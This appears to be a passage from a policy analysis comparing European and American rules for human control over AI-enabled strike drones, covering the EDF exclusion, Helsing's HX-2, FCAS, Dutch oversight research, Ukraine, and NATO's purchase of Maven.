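Outside the EDF, each government sets its own conditions. Germany has been buying strike drones since 2025, including the HX-2 from the Munich company Helsing. Helsing claims that the HX-2 can search for, recognise and attack targets without a radio link, and that a person stays in or on the loop for all critical decisions. Both claims can be true only if the person makes the critical decisions before the link fails. German policy wouldn't prevent this. The 2021 coalition agreement rejected weapons completely outside human control, but a soldier decides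 to launch every HX-2.

FCAS, the joint combat air programme of France, Germany and Spain, brought in ethical advice much earlier. Its plans combine a crewed fighter with drones. Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up a forum on the responsible use of technology in the programme, and its members applied the EU's civilian checklist for trustworthy AI to planned functions such as recognising targets. This is the right time to influence a design, because changing a screen or a radio is cheap before anyone has built it, but the forum can only advise. The EDF has also awarded €9.6 million to GARUDA, a related research project on uncrewed combat aircraft led by the French aerospace research agency ONERA. The European Commission's award decision does not show who would approve a shot.

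The Dutch army has thought more than most about oversight, at least in its written policy. *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, a master's thesis (Schipper, 2025), uses the Dutch framework of three layers and three phases to look for gaps in the army's practice. It draws on three policy documents and interviews with 11 people who worked on military operations, law and technology. The thesis found that the law of armed conflict was deeply embedded in the army's culture, but that autonomous weapons exposed weaknesses in every phase. A thorough legal review before use was hard to carry out, the weapons could not reliably meet legal requirements during targeting, and responsibility became harder to establish afterwards.

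Schipper also considers the proposed Glassbox framework, which turns general principles into behaviour that testers can observe and audit. "Keep within the permitted area" is easy to test this way, but "Do not cause excessive civilian harm" is harder because it depends on a judgment about the particular attack. The thesis suggests that Dutch officers still lack a reliable way to build their country's long-standing commitment to human control into machines. It doesn't study a specific purchase, so it can't show that Dutch policy changed a weapon.

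The table compares these European cases with the American rules.

| Case | What a person must approve | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon funded by the EDF | Nothing in particular, but control over strikes on people must be possible | The exclusion does not mention it |
| HX-2 | "Critical decisions", according to Helsing, which does not define them | The drone can continue its attack, according to Helsing |
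| Dutch autonomous weapon | Its deployment, after weighing the target and circumstances | No duty to make it recallable |
| American semi-autonomous weapon | The target, or a specific group of targets | On an unmanned platform, it may not choose a new target |
| American autonomous weapon | Its deployment, after two rounds of senior review unless exempt | It must keep to the intended time and area, or stop |

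The American rules on lost links are more specific than any of the European ones. An American service would need senior approval for an HX-2 that searched for a new vehicle after losing its link, whereas the EDF could fund such a drone under the narrow reading of "strikes against humans". The American rule would therefore give a company designing a drone for both markets more reason than the European rules to change how the drone behaves after losing its link.

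This comparison covers only rules. Whether European and American drones behave differently depends on their software and the settings armies choose, and companies rarely publish either.

### Working with Ukraine and buying American software

European rules are harder to apply when the user is elsewhere. CMS reports that Small UAS, a project in the EDF's 2024 round, is developing a swarm of ten AI-driven drones that should fly further and survive longer. The European Office of Cyprus' *Commission mobilises €910 million to boost European defence and close capability gaps*, which reproduces the Commission's announcement, describes the project as Ukraine's, but the coordinator is a Romanian company, which can receive up to €11 million.

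The exclusion applies to that grant no matter who flies the drones. It limits what the project may develop, but not what Ukrainian engineers add later. They could connect the swarm to their own targeting software and fit explosives to it. They could also modify drones that European governments buy for Ukraine with national money, which the EDF exclusion never covered. Helsing alone has supplied Ukraine with thousands of strike drones.

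A European government could still attach conditions to a gift, such as a default setting that makes the drone abort. But it would have to ask soldiers under attack to accept a less effective weapon, and could not easily check whether they had changed the setting. Ukraine's experience may affect European designs more than European rules affect Ukrainian ones, since the European Parliament has urged armed forces to learn from Ukrainian innovation.

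Software that Europeans buy from the United States raises the opposite problem. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven, the American targeting software, from Palantir. It was designed for American commanders, and a person already has to give any order to attack. European officers can truthfully say that a human decides, but the American officers who approved the school in Minab as a target could truthfully say the same.

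Buyers can still change how they use such a product. CMS notes that defence procurement law influences testing, audit rights and control over updates. A European ministry can negotiate these terms much more easily before it signs the contract than after its staff depend on the software.

Companies and other bodies controlled by non-associated countries take part in 24% of EDF projects. The European Commission requires them to give guarantees about security and ownership, but not about how autonomous a weapon is.

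### Three views of the effect

Supporters of the exclusion can argue that it changes designs before companies apply. The Robert Schuman Foundation calculates that only about one in five proposals succeeded in the 2024 round, so a company has good reason to remove any function that might put its proposal at risk. The Commission would see only the safer design, and the change would never appear in the statistics. The lack of refusals is therefore consistent with a strong effect. Turek also points out that all 27 governments voted for the regulation, including some that had opposed "meaningful human control" as a standard in the treaty talks.

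The weakness of this argument is that a rule with no effect would also produce no refusals. Supporting the argument would require evidence that an engineer changed a design because of the exclusion, or that a condition in a grant agreement changed one, and no such evidence has emerged.

Critics can argue that human control is mostly a label for weapons that companies would have built anyway, and this fits the public evidence somewhat better. Armies have practical reasons to let a person choose the target, because automatic targeting still misses many camouflaged vehicles and wastes drones on the wrong ones. American forces, which have no such exclusion, also buy drones whose operators select the target. A company can also make a drone that attacks without a link to its operator and still describe a person as being in or on the loop, as Helsing does. European rules may still have had an effect,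 since the same companies might have gone further without them.

The opposite criticism is that restraint leaves Europe behind. Some governments clearly worry about this. In the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, ministers declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons and described their priority as maximising military capability, within the law, in the face of growing threats. The military argument behind this worry is serious. If an enemy jams every radio link, a force whose drones need approval for each strike may be unable to attack.

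The available figures suggest other causes of delay, however. In the 2023 round, companies waited an average of 176 days after the application deadline for a result and another 213 for a signed grant, almost 13 months in total. The European Commission blames the second wait mainly on security arrangements and governments' slowness to agree their share of the costs. In some projects, licences to send information between EU countries caused delays of 10 to 18 months. The average project has 19 participants from eight countries, and some have more than 50 participants. Small and medium-sized companies did complain of unexpected costs from ethics reviews, but the reviews are not among the main reasons for delay.

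Money is a larger constraint. CMS writes that European spending on defence innovation is far below the American level and is split among national systems. The EDF provides only about 11% of what EU countries spend on defence research and development, and its exclusion does not apply to the rest of that spending.

These figures can't include weapons that nobody proposed. If a company decided not to develop a drone that needs no radio link to hunt soldiers because of the exclusion, Europe may have lost a useful weapon, avoided a dangerous one, or both. Europe would lose little while such drones perform badly, but it would lose more if they became reliable. Governments would then have to decide whether to keep an exclusion that stopped them from buying a weapon that worked.
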